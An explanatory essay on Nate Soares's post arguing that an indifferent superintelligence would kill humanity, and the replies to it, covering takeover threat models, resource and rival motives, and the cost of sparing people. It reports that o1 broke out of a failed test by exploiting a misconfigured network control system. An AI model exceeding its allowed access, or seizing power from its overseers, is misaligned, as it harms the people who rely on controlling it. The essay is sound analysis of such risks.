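# Nate Soares's "But why would the AI kill us?" and the replies to it

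## What the post claims, and what it leaves out

*But why would the AI kill us?*, a short essay by Nate Soares, argues that a very capable AI would destroy humans even if it had nothing against them. Soares published it in April 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum where people have argued about the dangers of AI for well over a decade. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has shifted its main focus from technical research to politics and public persuasion. He moved from chief executive to president around the time of that shift, according to MIRI's newsletter. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said its objective was to get the major powers to halt work on the most advanced AI systems everywhere.

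In this debate, a superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humanity at reaching its goals, including through science and engineering. Alignment is the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, and a misaligned AI is one that ended up with different goals. A takeover happens when misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans. Soares assumes a superintelligence that is free to act as it chooses and asks what would happen to people. He doesn't discuss how a takeover might come about.

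The comments under the essay are many times longer than the essay itself. The most important is a long reply by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who thought Soares had skipped the question that matters.

### The ants

Soares wrote partly in answer to Katja Grace's *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), which starts from an exchange that comes up in discussions of advanced AI. One person hopes that the AI would trade with humans instead of killing them, and another replies that humans don't trade with ants.

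Grace thought the reply was wrong about ants. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing off other insects or checking for leaks behind walls. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, so she guessed that five dollars' worth of sugar would hire one to keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. In her view, people don't make this trade mainly because they can't explain it to the ants, whereas an AI could talk to humans.

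Soares does not dispute the point about communication. He argues that trade stops once the AI can rearrange the atoms in a person into a better trading partner, and that humans are probably not the best partner those atoms could make. In a footnote, he suggests a drone that would work without payment. Grace had conceded that ants can do things people can't, and that at some point people will have no such advantage over AI. She denied only that this must coincide with AI's rise to power. Their positions are closer than they look, since she is writing about a period, of unknown length, in which humans still have something to sell, and Soares is writing about what comes after it.

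He also wrote the post because other people's versions of the argument had irritated him. He doesn't claim the points are new. He had been repeating them aloud and wanted them in one place.

The essay is a dialogue with an unnamed sceptic, who falls back from one objection to the next. The sceptic first argues that the AI has no reason to go out of its way to kill anyone, then that the Earth holds too little energy to bother with when there are asteroids. Next, the sceptic suggests that the AI might leave people alone "for some reason", since people haven't killed all the cows and there are still horses. Finally, the sceptic suggests that the AI might care about humans a tiny bit. Soares answers the earlier objections with two reasons for killing: the AI could use the resources humans live on, and humans could build a rival AI. He mostly declines to argue about the last objection.

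### What "indifferent" means

An indifferent AI's goals give human life no positive or negative weight. Soares extends this indifference to sentient life in general, so his argument doesn't cover an AI that cares about animals but not people.

The AI Soares describes is indifferent to humans. It would kill people only where their deaths helped it with something else or followed from whatever else it was doing. An AI that hated humans would use resources just to harm them, and would hunt down the last survivor even in a place it had no other use for. Soares borrows a line from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who said that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

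An AI could also have a use for humans and still be indifferent to them. When the car arrived, the horse population collapsed. On Soares's account, the horses that remained after they stopped being economically useful are kept because some people like horses. Cows survive in large numbers because nobody yet knows how to turn the matter in a cow into something more useful than a cow, and if cultured meat succeeds, their numbers may collapse too. An indifferent AI could likewise keep humans for years while they were useful, but it would have no reason to keep them once it had a better alternative.

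Most of the later argument is about AIs that care slightly about humans. Suppose an AI would give up a trillionth of its resources, but no more, to keep humans alive. By any everyday standard that is contempt, but it is not indifference. Soares's argument applies to such an AI only if sparing humanity (leaving living humans alive after a takeover, even though this leaves less for the AI's other aims) would take more than a trillionth of its resources.

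### The conditional and its missing premise

Soares therefore claims only that a superintelligence will kill humans if it is indifferent to them. He adds in passing a second condition, that more resources would help the AI reach its goals. An AI whose only goal was to prove one theorem and then switch itself off might be indifferent to humans but have no use for more resources.

Commenters found other conditions that Soares had left unstated. One pointed out that the AI must have the power to kill everyone, and thought the first AI to try might well fail. Another noticed that Soares always writes of "the AI", as though one system would run the world. This commenter accepted the argument for a single AI but thought that scenario unlikely. Someone else replied that the number hardly matters, since several AIs could agree to divide the universe without including humanity in the talks. That is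 a fair answer to the objection about number, but it assumes that AIs would find it easier to bargain with one another than with people, which another commenter doubted.

The biggest gap is between the conditional and a forecast that people will die. The forecast also requires that the superintelligence people actually build will be indifferent. Soares says he believes this in the essay's last lines. He writes that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem, which humanity is not on track to solve. He means care that lasts "in the limit of capability, under reflection", once the AI has become as able as it will ever be and has thought its own values through. An AI that behaves kindly today could still fail that test. He then names two ideas for the reader to look up and ends the essay there.

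The first is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If it is true, nobody can count on an AI becoming kind just because it becomes more intelligent. But the thesis is only about which minds are possible, so it doesn't settle whether a given training method would produce an indifferent superintelligence or a caring one.

The second is the fragility of value. In the comments, Soares distinguishes it from the complexity of value, the idea that what humans want is intricate. He thinks an AI can still learn something intricate, but that it will also learn many similar concepts, such as what people think they want or what their present behaviour suggests they want, and its makers may give it one of those as its goal by mistake. Fragility is the claim that a powerful optimiser given almost, but not exactly, human values would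 produce a future of little worth.

That is a strong claim about how good the future would be, but weaker evidence about whether anyone now living survives. A future could lose nearly all its potential value and still have a few billion people leading ordinary lives in a small part of it. Fragility as Soares defines it doesn't rule this out, and the essay gives no further argument that does.

When commenters kept raising this gap, Soares acknowledged, "for the third time, with some exasperation", that the essay alone was not enough to show that everyone will probably die, and that the argument also depended on a key further claim, that AI is unlikely to care at all.

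### The quarrel over scope

Christiano's reply provoked the exasperation. Christiano argued that a superintelligence would give up so few resources by sparing humanity that even a faint preference for or against human survival would outweigh them. So "the crux of the issue" was whether the AI would have such a preference, and Soares had not discussed that.

Soares answered that he had never meant to. He confirmed that he doesn't think about the question much, and said he wrote the essay to collect the basics. In his experience, people who ask why an AI would kill them are wondering why it wouldn't just leave them alone, trade with them, or care about them in particular, not about exotic bargains with aliens. Many get stuck before they see what indifference leads to. He thought Christiano had already accepted that part and moved on to ingenious reasons why an AI might care slightly, which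 Soares called "galaxy-brained" and off-topic. To make the scope clearer, he added an opening sentence that presents the essay as an answer to why an AI "truly indifferent to humanity" would destroy all life that began on Earth.

Another commenter, who agreed with Christiano almost entirely, objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who ends up with the "cosmic endowment", the participants' usual term for all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. Soares cares more about the endowment. Yudkowsky, meanwhile, was telling podcast audiences that death was nearly certain, and many people took Soares to be saying the same. If survival on a small share of resources is likely, the commenter argued, then talk of near-certain death frightens people into supporting a cause that Soares favours for other reasons.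 By the same standard, climate activists shouldn't claim that one missed emissions target will soon kill every human being. The commenter did not accuse Soares of lying, but worried that the claim had received less scrutiny because it was convenient.

Soares rejected the charge. He said he had thought little about the details, because he cares mostly about making the future of the physical universe wonderful, but that he saw no plausible path for humanity that avoided something he would squarely call death. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that humanity would live on, confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome improbable. He also doubted that most people care chiefly about themselves and their loved ones, and guessed that those who think they do would find on reflection that they were mistaken. This last remark doesn't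 help his case, because a warning has to be accurate for the people who hear it, with the concerns they have now.

The commenter accepted the clarification but raised a different objection. The new sentence rules out an AI that values humans a little for their own sake, but an indifferent AI might still have instrumental reasons to spare them, such as what it could gain from trading with them or studying them, or uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond to a massacre. The commenter also meant something better than confinement under primitive technology, since a small share of the reachable resources would provide much more than that.

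The commenter has the stronger argument about scope. The sceptic in the dialogue argues from how little energy the Earth holds, and speculates that the AI might spare people for some unspecified reason. Soares chose to answer both arguments, and also to answer Grace, who writes entirely about trade. Reasons of this kind are therefore part of his topic, and an indifferent AI could act on any of them. The added sentence answers only half of Christiano's objection.

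The thread also offers a little evidence that the confusion is real. One reader had assumed that everyone in these circles put extinction at more than 90% of the possible outcomes if AI goes wrong, and was surprised to find disagreement. The reader no longer knew whether people used "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability of catastrophe, to mean the chance of a misaligned AI, of everyone dying, or of things going badly in some general way.

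### What counts as death

Part of the disagreement comes from how broadly Soares uses the word "kill". He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something *like* humans, but this gives him little comfort. He suggests that people who set out to preserve nature might also improve it, perhaps by ending the suffering of wild animals, until it was no longer quite nature. An AI might similarly try to preserve humanity and end up with an optimised facsimile, which Soares counts as killing us.

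Soares treats stored minds similarly. An AI might scan human brains before destroying the bodies and later sell the scans to aliens who would pay for them. He finds this plausible, and he wouldn't bet heavily against humanity getting some small future on an asteroid turned into a computer, or in an alien zoo. But he classes such outcomes as exotic afterlives, along with "rescue simulations", in which somebody elsewhere recreates the dead inside a computer. He observes that most people profess belief in an afterlife but still warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it.

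Others in the thread used different definitions of being killed. One commenter, giving rough odds of mass death after a takeover, did not count cases where the AI preserves everyone's brains and revives the people later. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same events but report very different chances that "the AI kills us".

Soares's view that people would still be killed if the AI kept scans of them probably matches ordinary usage. In a separate exchange with Christiano, he said that most people he meets doubt that a digital copy would be them, and would call the destruction of their bodies death even if a backup survived. He conceded that leaving out the possibility might mislead people, and he considered adding footnotes. But the definition settles less of the dispute than it seems to, because the commenter who raised the charge of misleading people was talking about humans who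 get a share of the resources and go on living. The two sides agree that this wouldn't count as death, but disagree about how likely it is.

By 2025 Soares had dropped the condition "if indifferent" from the claim. He and Yudkowsky called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title whose only condition is that somebody builds a superintelligence. The title is right only if the premise that Soares left unargued in 2023 is true, or close to it. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they explain how literally to take the title. They mean it as a person means "You'll die!" when a friend is about to drink poison, and they don't claim complete certainty. Someone giving that warning wouldn't stop to add that a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend but leave them paralyzed from the neck down.

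The vial analogy is a good defence against pedants, but it doesn't answer the 2023 commenter. The shouted warning is honest only if the poison nearly always kills, and that was the point in dispute. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%. Someone who gave the poison similar odds of killing would still knock the vial out of their friend's hand, but they would have to shout a different warning to be honest.

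## Two reasons an indifferent AI would kill: resources and rivals

Soares thinks either reason, resources or rivals, would be enough on its own, though they apply to different people. A village that had lost all its technology could never build a rival, but it would still need sunlight that the AI could use. A well-equipped colony that lived on something the AI had no use for would not be competing for resources, but it might still build a rival.

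### Fuel and sunlight

The resource argument starts from the premise that more matter and energy would let an AI pursue almost any goal faster or on a larger scale. Animals eat plants and each other for the energy they contain, and an AI could burn living things for fuel.

Soares has two answers to the sceptic's point that the Earth holds little energy compared with everything beyond it. First, taking the Sun's energy would also kill people. If the AI built a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around the Sun that captures nearly all its light, the Earth would freeze over. Second, an indifferent AI could take energy from both the Sun and the biosphere, so the relevant comparison is between the energy in the biosphere and the energy needed to harvest it. If the biosphere holds more, the AI would take that energy too.

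In this case, people die as a side effect. The AI has no more interest in killing them than a builder who fills in a pond has in killing frogs. Christiano thought the Dyson sphere would matter much less than the by-products of rapid industrialisation, which he expected to wreck the climate.

One commenter found a gap in Soares's second answer. An AI has limited machines and attention at any given time, and machines sent to strip the last living matter from Antarctica could be taking Mercury apart instead. The harvest therefore has to yield more than the next best use of the same machines, not just more than it consumes. Another commenter replied that an AI short of machines would make building more of them a priority. That seems right in the long run, so the objection gives the AI a reason to delay harvesting the biosphere, but not to spare it permanently.

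### How much energy the biosphere holds

In support, Soares wrote that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. He warned that he was recalling the figure from a calculation he had last done years earlier.

Published figures allow a rough check. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, about 450 billion of it in plants. *Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) uses a figure of about 35 billion joules of chemical energy per tonne of carbon. Dry living matter weighs about twice as much as the carbon in it, so it holds about 17.5 megajoules per kilogram, close to the value for dry firewood. Sunlight reaching the ground averages 185 watts per square metre over land, according to *The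 energy balance over land and sea*, and about the same over the whole globe. This amounts to 16 megajoules per square metre each day.

Vikaspedia's *Global Forest Resources Assessment*, which repeats the United Nations' 2025 survey, puts forest carbon at 172 tonnes per hectare, 44% of it in living matter.

| Area | Living carbon per square metre | Energy if burned | Equivalent in sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
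| Whole Earth | 1.1 kg | 38 MJ | 2.4 days |
| All land | 3.2 kg | 110 MJ | 7 days |
| Forest | 7.6 kg | 265 MJ | 17 days |

Soares's figure is about right for well-wooded land but about four times too high for the planet as a whole. Most of the difference comes from the oceans, which cover 71% of the surface and hold only about 1% of the living carbon.

The error doesn't affect the basic argument, which needs only a net gain, and two days of sunlight is enough for that. But the amount matters a great deal to Soares's further claim that the extra energy would speed the AI up, letting its probes reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

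The whole biosphere holds about 19 × 10²¹ joules. Humanity used about 0.53 × 10²¹ joules in 2013, by the figures Schramski and colleagues give, so an AI running an economy of that size could live off the biosphere for about 36 years. That would be valuable early on, although recoverable fossil fuels probably hold more energy and nuclear fuels certainly do. An AI that had already covered the Earth with solar collectors would gain only about two days' worth of energy. An AI with a Dyson sphere would gain almost nothing, because the Sun gives off roughly 4 × 10²⁶ watts and takes only about 50 microseconds to put out as much energy as the biosphere holds.

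Human bodies hold about a ten-thousandth of the energy stored in the biosphere. Burning the bodies of everyone now living would power the 2013 economy for a day and a half. Yudkowsky's line about atoms is true, but people's atoms are among the least valuable things an AI would take from them. The danger in the resource argument is almost entirely that people would lose sunlight, land and a livable climate. Only a completely indifferent AI would have a motive to use the biosphere as fuel.

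### The next superintelligence

People who have just built one superintelligence might build another. Soares accepts that humanity alone might be no match for the first AI, but a second could be a problem for it. He thinks killing people would be easier for the first AI than making all its infrastructure robust against whatever they build next, or monitoring everyone closely enough to stop every attempt while they try to subvert the monitoring.

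In this case the AI kills people on purpose, though still without malice. It does so to remove a capability, so any other way of removing it that took no more effort would work just as well. Several objections in the replies to *But why would the AI kill us?* rely on this point.

One commenter suggested that the AI could wreck human technology instead of killing everyone, since eight billion people living as their ancestors did 200,000 years ago wouldn't produce a superintelligence any time soon. But the commenter admitted that most people depend on global supply chains and might die anyway. Another proposed the milder step of confiscating the processors that AI runs on. Someone objected that if people were still trying to build a friendly competitor, the AI would very probably squash them, since people who had succeeded once would likely succeed again. The second commenter answered that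 a competitor would no longer be a serious threat once the AI had seized all the available computing power.

The commenter who had earlier accused Soares of misleading people disputed the claim about monitoring. They argued that several superintelligent guards for every human, along with the staff to run a human habitat, would use little energy compared with what it takes to keep the humans alive. The guards would be more copies of the same AIs and robots that secured everything else in the AI's society. This is a strong reply, because the clever humans Soares pictures outwitting a surveillance system would each have to outwit several minds far cleverer than any human.

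One commenter objected that a superintelligence would be much better than people at building the next superintelligence, so human efforts wouldn't be competitive and its main worry would be whether its own successors kept its goals. Another replied that an AI can have more than one problem at a time. The first commenter answered that the human threat would last only if intelligence had a ceiling somewhat above the human level, so that the first superintelligence couldn't pull far ahead. Otherwise the rival argument applies only to a transition period, before any AI is dominant.

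That restriction seems correct. A newly escaped AI with few robots couldn't guard billions of people or be sure it had found every processor, so killing people might look safest. Christiano found it more plausible that a weak AI would kill most humans to win a conflict than that a very powerful one would. But a weak AI would need people to run the power stations and chip factories. The rival argument is therefore strongest for an AI that can already do without human workers but can't yet keep people under control. One commenter thought fear of a rival would lead an AI to kill people only in "a very narrow range of possibilities".

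Soares calls the outcome overdetermined, but the two reasons largely apply at different times. An AI has the most reason to fear a rival soon after a takeover, and less as it grows stronger. It threatens our sunlight only once it can build on a scale large enough to block the Sun. An AI might therefore spare humanity while rivals are a concern and still cut off its sunlight later.

### Cows, horses and hotdogs

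Soares uses cows and horses to illustrate what he expects to happen to humans once an AI has something more useful. He and Yudkowsky returned to the horse example in 2025 in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, a page on their book's website. They say that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, and that the same fate would be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. They add that it would have fallen further if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride.

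The usual economic reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrated it with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (September 2024). In Freedonia, ten hotdogs take 6 hours of labour and fifteen buns take 4. In Sylvania, either batch takes 10 hours. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 18 + 8 = 26 hours and Sylvania works 30 + 20 = 50.

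Now suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, in 16 + 9 = 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs in 45 hours. Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, so each country has its 30 buns and 30 hotdogs. Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five, even though Freedonia is faster at making both. The trade works because in the time each country takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog, such as the two used here, benefits both.

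The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out some of Freedonia's options. Freedonia gains from buying Sylvania's slowly made hotdogs only because it has a limited number of workers, who can't make buns and hotdogs at once. If Freedonia could easily copy its workers, as an AI can copy itself, it could put the copies in Sylvania's kitchens, make the 45 hotdogs in 27 hours instead of 45, and keep them all. Soares's "better trading partner" takes this idea further, since the AI would also reuse the matter in the old workers.

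Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that a worker earns enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that there would always be some task humans should do if the aim were to maximise total output, but argues that the pay might still be too low to survive on. Yudkowsky observes that it isn't always profitable to give a horse the hay it needs. Humans need land and sunlight, and he thinks it would be odd if they could turn a given amount of sunlight into more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could.

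A reply posted later that month, *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, explains the problem differently. In Ricardo's original model, a country that dislikes the terms can refuse to trade and make everything itself. Horses never had that choice, so on this view the theory of comparative advantage never applied to them. If a dictator of England had conquered Portugal, he would still have wanted to divide the work efficiently, but how well the Portuguese did would have depended on what he wanted. Likewise, if people could do something valuable with sunlight, a superintelligence could probably force them to do it.

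This is a better diagnosis than Yudkowsky's, because it would still hold if human labour were worth a great deal. Useful people might be kept alive as slaves, but they would have a claim on the gains only if they had the power to refuse. Ngo made a more general version of the point in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* in March 2026. Ngo argues that economists tend to assume each party follows its own rational interest, and so overlook whether people could survive if others turned on them. In a short section on AI, Ngo lists ideas that may suffer from this habit but mostly leaves the criticism to the reader, and admits that people who think in economic terms have made some good forecasts about AI. Several commenters objected that economists have studied threats and commitments for decades.

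A commenter on the horse essay added that the value of human help could be negative. If a toddler offers to cook dinner with $77 worth of your ingredients, then once you count the supervision and the waste, there may be no price at which you should accept. Another commenter thought this dismissed the principle too quickly, because the AI's time might be so valuable that it would gain by leaving some tasks to people, however badly they did them.

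The fullest case against the horse analogy is *What About The Horses?* by the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2025). It defends an earlier post, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, which argues that engines could replace everything horses did, whereas AIs and humans are imperfect substitutes. Humans, unlike horses, can also use new technology and capital to become more productive. And humans own the AIs, so they will spend some of the proceeds on things other humans make. These are serious points about an economy in which people still hold property. After a takeover, though, humans would no longer own the AIs, and it is doubtful that they could use the new technology to become more productive, since the AI would decide who got to use it.

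The horse population figures are less grim than Yudkowsky's image of useless horses going to the glue factory. A commenter on the same essay put the number of horses in the United States at about 20 million around 1912, 4.5 million in 1959 and 6.65 million now. The commenter attributed the partial recovery to the pleasure people take in riding, which supports Soares's view that horses are still around because people like them, not because they are useful. The earlier fall of 78% is good evidence that a useless population shrinks. But owners could have caused it over half a century just by breeding fewer animals, so it is poor evidence that anyone kills the ones already alive.

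A commenter suggested that an AI might also keep people for study, if it valued the information in them above the energy in their atoms. Someone replied that such an AI would probably confine people, or take their brains apart to scan them. It would let them live freely only if it had the very specific goal of learning how free humans behave and couldn't find out by simulation.

### One AI or many, and how much they want

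People who expect a single AI to end up in charge usually expect an intelligence explosion, in which the first AI able to improve itself uses each gain to make the next, until it is more capable than everything else combined. One commenter who set out the steps found most of them plausible but wanted an argument for the last step, that such a system would act as one coherent agent. It might instead resemble a crowd of competitors that copy one another's successes.

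Another participant thought there might well be several groups of AIs, though he put the probability at no more than 80%, and he didn't expect this to help humans. He pointed out that European colonial powers fought each other constantly and still conquered other peoples. To humans, several AIs that cooperated against them would look much like a single AI.

The number of AIs makes little difference to the resource argument, because several indifferent AIs would use up the Sun as readily as one. It matters more to the rival argument, because an AI that already faces powerful competitors has less reason to single out the one that humans might build, although it might worry that humans would side with its enemies. If there are many AIs, the argument that they would kill us also requires every AI with a say to be indifferent. If AIs can bargain over the universe, as Soares's defenders suppose,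 one that cared about people could ask for their survival as part of the deal.

The AIs might also want very little. Yudkowsky answers that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would count it as a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and he argues that training them for this makes them tenacious. His example is o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, which had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text in a security test. The program had failed to start, so o1 scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text.

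The example is good evidence of tenacity, since the model went to unusual lengths to finish a task. But the task had a definite end, so this is little reason to think an AI would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky tries to fill this gap by arguing that an AI with many untidy goals will probably have at least one that it can always serve a little better with more energy, and that even a lazy AI might build a servant that isn't lazy. He says only that it might, and a lazy AI might equally not bother. The commercial argument is stronger because it doesn't require every AI to be ambitious. If companies keep building new ones, a single AI that wants the Sun and can take it will be enough.

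Some commenters doubted that anyone could do engineering on this scale. One thought that machines able to rearrange matter atom by atom might be physically impossible, in which case no AI could directly turn a person into a better trading partner. But ordinary industry would be enough to cover farmland with solar panels or replace workers with robots. Another commenter argued that the solar system doesn't contain enough material to enclose the Sun. Someone replied that Mercury, Venus and Mars could supply it. Together, those planets contain enough rock and metal for a shell more than two centimetres thick at Mercury's average distance from the Sun.

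How long that would take is much less certain. One commenter expected an AI to destroy the Earth eventually, but would have been modestly surprised if it dimmed the Sun by more than a fifth within a couple of decades. The commenter found a century plausible. If it took that long, most people alive at the takeover would die of old age before the Earth froze, unless something else the AI did killed them first.

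## What it would cost to spare humanity

Soares's two reasons assume that an AI would be better off with humans dead. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. For comparison, he put a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year. Because the gain would be so small, he argued, even a faint preference for or against human survival would determine whether the AI killed everyone.

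He thought guarding against a rival would take just as few resources. In his view, even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion.

### Why time is the main cost

Sparing people would mainly delay an AI, because it would have to hold back for a while to keep the by-products of its industry from killing them. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He thought it would be hours or days if progress were very rapid, as MIRI expects.

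Even a short delay has a permanent cost, because the expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how fast this happens. A signal sent today at the speed of light could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years, a region that holds about 20 billion galaxies. Measured against the present spacing of the galaxies, that radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord calls it one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. He puts the total number of stars within reach at between 10²¹ and 10²³, which gives these losses:

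| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 in 44 trillion | 23 million to 2.3 billion |
| 1 day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 550 million to 55 billion |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 17 billion to 1.7 trillion |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 200 billion to 20 trillion |
| 5 years | 1 in 1 billion | 1 trillion to 100 trillion |

Christiano's range therefore covers delays from about two days to five years, and his guess of a month falls comfortably inside it.

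Ord finds nearly the same proportional losses whether the AI's spacecraft travel at 2% of the speed of light, 100%, or any speed in between. Stars also burn while the AI waits, but they radiate less than a thousandth of their mass as light, so this hardly matters to an AI that can use much of the rest. The calculation assumes that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, which is the standard view but not settled. Without acceleration, galaxies would not move permanently out of reach in this way, and the AI would lose less by waiting.

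One commenter thought an AI that couldn't convert its home planet into an ideal base would lose a substantial fraction of the future. That is hard to reconcile with Ord's figures, which imply an AI would have to wait about 50 million years to lose 1%. A poor start would delay it far less than that. If an AI's industry grows by repeated doubling, starting at half the size delays it by one doubling time.

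### Planet, shelters or scans

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research published in September 2025, compares the resources and time an AI would give up to protect people in different ways. Preserving the Earth would take the most, though he thought it would probably still be less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people alive in shelters would take less, and he expected this to slow the AI by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Keeping people alive only as uploads, which are software copied from their brains, might take about a trillionth of its resources.

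In the comments, Greenblatt suggested that the AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make the shelters, pause while it rounded people up, and then finish expanding. Preserving the planet would mean doing more of the growth in space, which he thought would delay the AI by less than three years and probably less than one. Uploading also takes time, since the AI has to gather people and scan them before they die. He therefore thought that keeping people alive in their bodies might set the AI back anywhere from about as much as uploading them to a thousand times as much.

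After that, sustaining humanity would take trivial resources for an AI that doesn't care which stars it gets. On Ord's lower star count, the AI would lose as much by permanently leaving people the whole Sun as it would from a delay of a sixth of a millisecond.

This matters if an AI has only a small motivation to keep humans alive, meaning it would devote only a tiny share of its resources to them. If it would give up at most a trillionth of its resources, it would accept a delay of about two days. That might be enough for scans but not for shelters, let alone a living planet.

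### Seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky approached the cost from the other end in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He was answering people who think the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone. Suppose it builds a Dyson sphere but leaves a gap so that sunlight still reaches us. The Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius, 6.4 million metres. At the Earth's distance d of 150 billion metres, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The share that has to get through the gap is therefore

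πr² ÷ 4πd² = r² ÷ 4d² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The same share of the $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Arnault would never miss $77, but he won't send it to you for that reason alone. He could spend it on an expensive cookie, but Yudkowsky says that this depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

Commenters objected to using Arnault as the example. He has given about $100 million to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another commenter pointed out that he can't give $77 to everyone, since that would cost more than $600 billion, whereas the AI would have to spare only one Earth. These are fair objections to the example, but they don't address the claim it illustrates, that a powerful mind won't give up even a small part of its wealth for something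 it has no interest in.

A commenter made a more useful correction, noting that Yudkowsky compares the gap with the Sun's output alone, though the AI would also have the rest of the reachable universe. As a share of the output of all Ord's stars, the lost sunlight is at least 10²¹ times smaller. The AI would lose vastly more from a month's delay, so Yudkowsky's figure, though small, measures the wrong loss.

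Christiano and Yudkowsky can both be right. An AI will spare humanity if it values human survival more than what it would lose by the delay. Yudkowsky is writing about an AI that places no value on human survival, so it wouldn't spare us however small the loss. Christiano is writing about one that places a little value on it and could therefore spare us if the loss were small enough. Yudkowsky himself estimates that keeping us alive would take relatively little power. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive would need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight falling on the Earth. He says that something that wanted to keep us alive wouldn't need a large solar system to do it.

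### From caring slightly to spending slightly

A commenter under Greenblatt's post thought it was a fallacy to infer that an AI that cares slightly about people would devote a slight share of its resources to them. A billionth of everything might still be a galaxy of a hundred billion suns, or twenty galaxies on Ord's count. If the AI would rather have the galaxy than the humans, it will take the galaxy, however small a share of the total that is. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples, unless they tire of peaches or like variety for its own sake.

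Another reader, commenting on Redwood Research's copy of the post, gave numbers that can be used to test this. Suppose an AI loses 1 unit of value for every human it kills and gains 1,000 for every star it uses. If it killed eight billion people, it would lose 8 billion units, the value of eight million stars. The reader concluded that such an AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing people, but would give them nothing beyond what they needed to live.

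The calculations support only part of this. The AI would leave people the solar system, which is worth 1,000 units to it. But by delaying a month it would lose at least 17 billion stars, or 17 trillion units, about 2,000 times what it would lose by killing everyone. With Ord's higher star count, the ratio is about 200,000. The longest delay this AI would accept is between 13 seconds and 21 minutes, so it would let us keep the Sun but still wreck the Earth to leave sooner. To wait a month, it would have to value each person at between two and two hundred stars, which is more than most people would mean by caring slightly.

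*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) argues that the proportion of receding galaxies lost each year matters, not the number. Ord is weighing delay against improvements to the whole enterprise. If waiting a year made every spacecraft faster by one part in five billion, the gain would make up for the delay, and the larger the universe, the larger the gain. That reasoning doesn't carry over to sparing humanity, because there are eight billion people however many stars the AI can reach, so an AI that just adds up lives and stars will care how many stars it loses.

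Greenblatt replied that he hadn't assumed diminishing returns. He meant that an AI that cared slightly would be willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of whatever it had, even if that was an enormous amount. He agreed that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter wouldn't spare anyone. But humans often care about more than that, and he thought even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The commenter agreed that this described people and parliaments but thought it a poor description of AIs that learn by trial and reward.

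Diminishing returns would be enough. If each doubling of its stars were worth 1,000 units to the AI, it would lose about 0.00000002 units from a month's delay, far less than the 1 unit it would lose by killing a single person. A firm rule against killing anyone already there would also work, because the AI wouldn't weigh people against stars. But the commenter is right that, without some such feature, caring slightly about people wouldn't lead the AI to give up a small part of its resources for them. Christiano's claim that even tiny preferences would dominate holds only if "tiny" means a tiny share of everything the AI values, and with this many stars at stake a tiny share can be an enormous amount.

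### When sparing people is expensive

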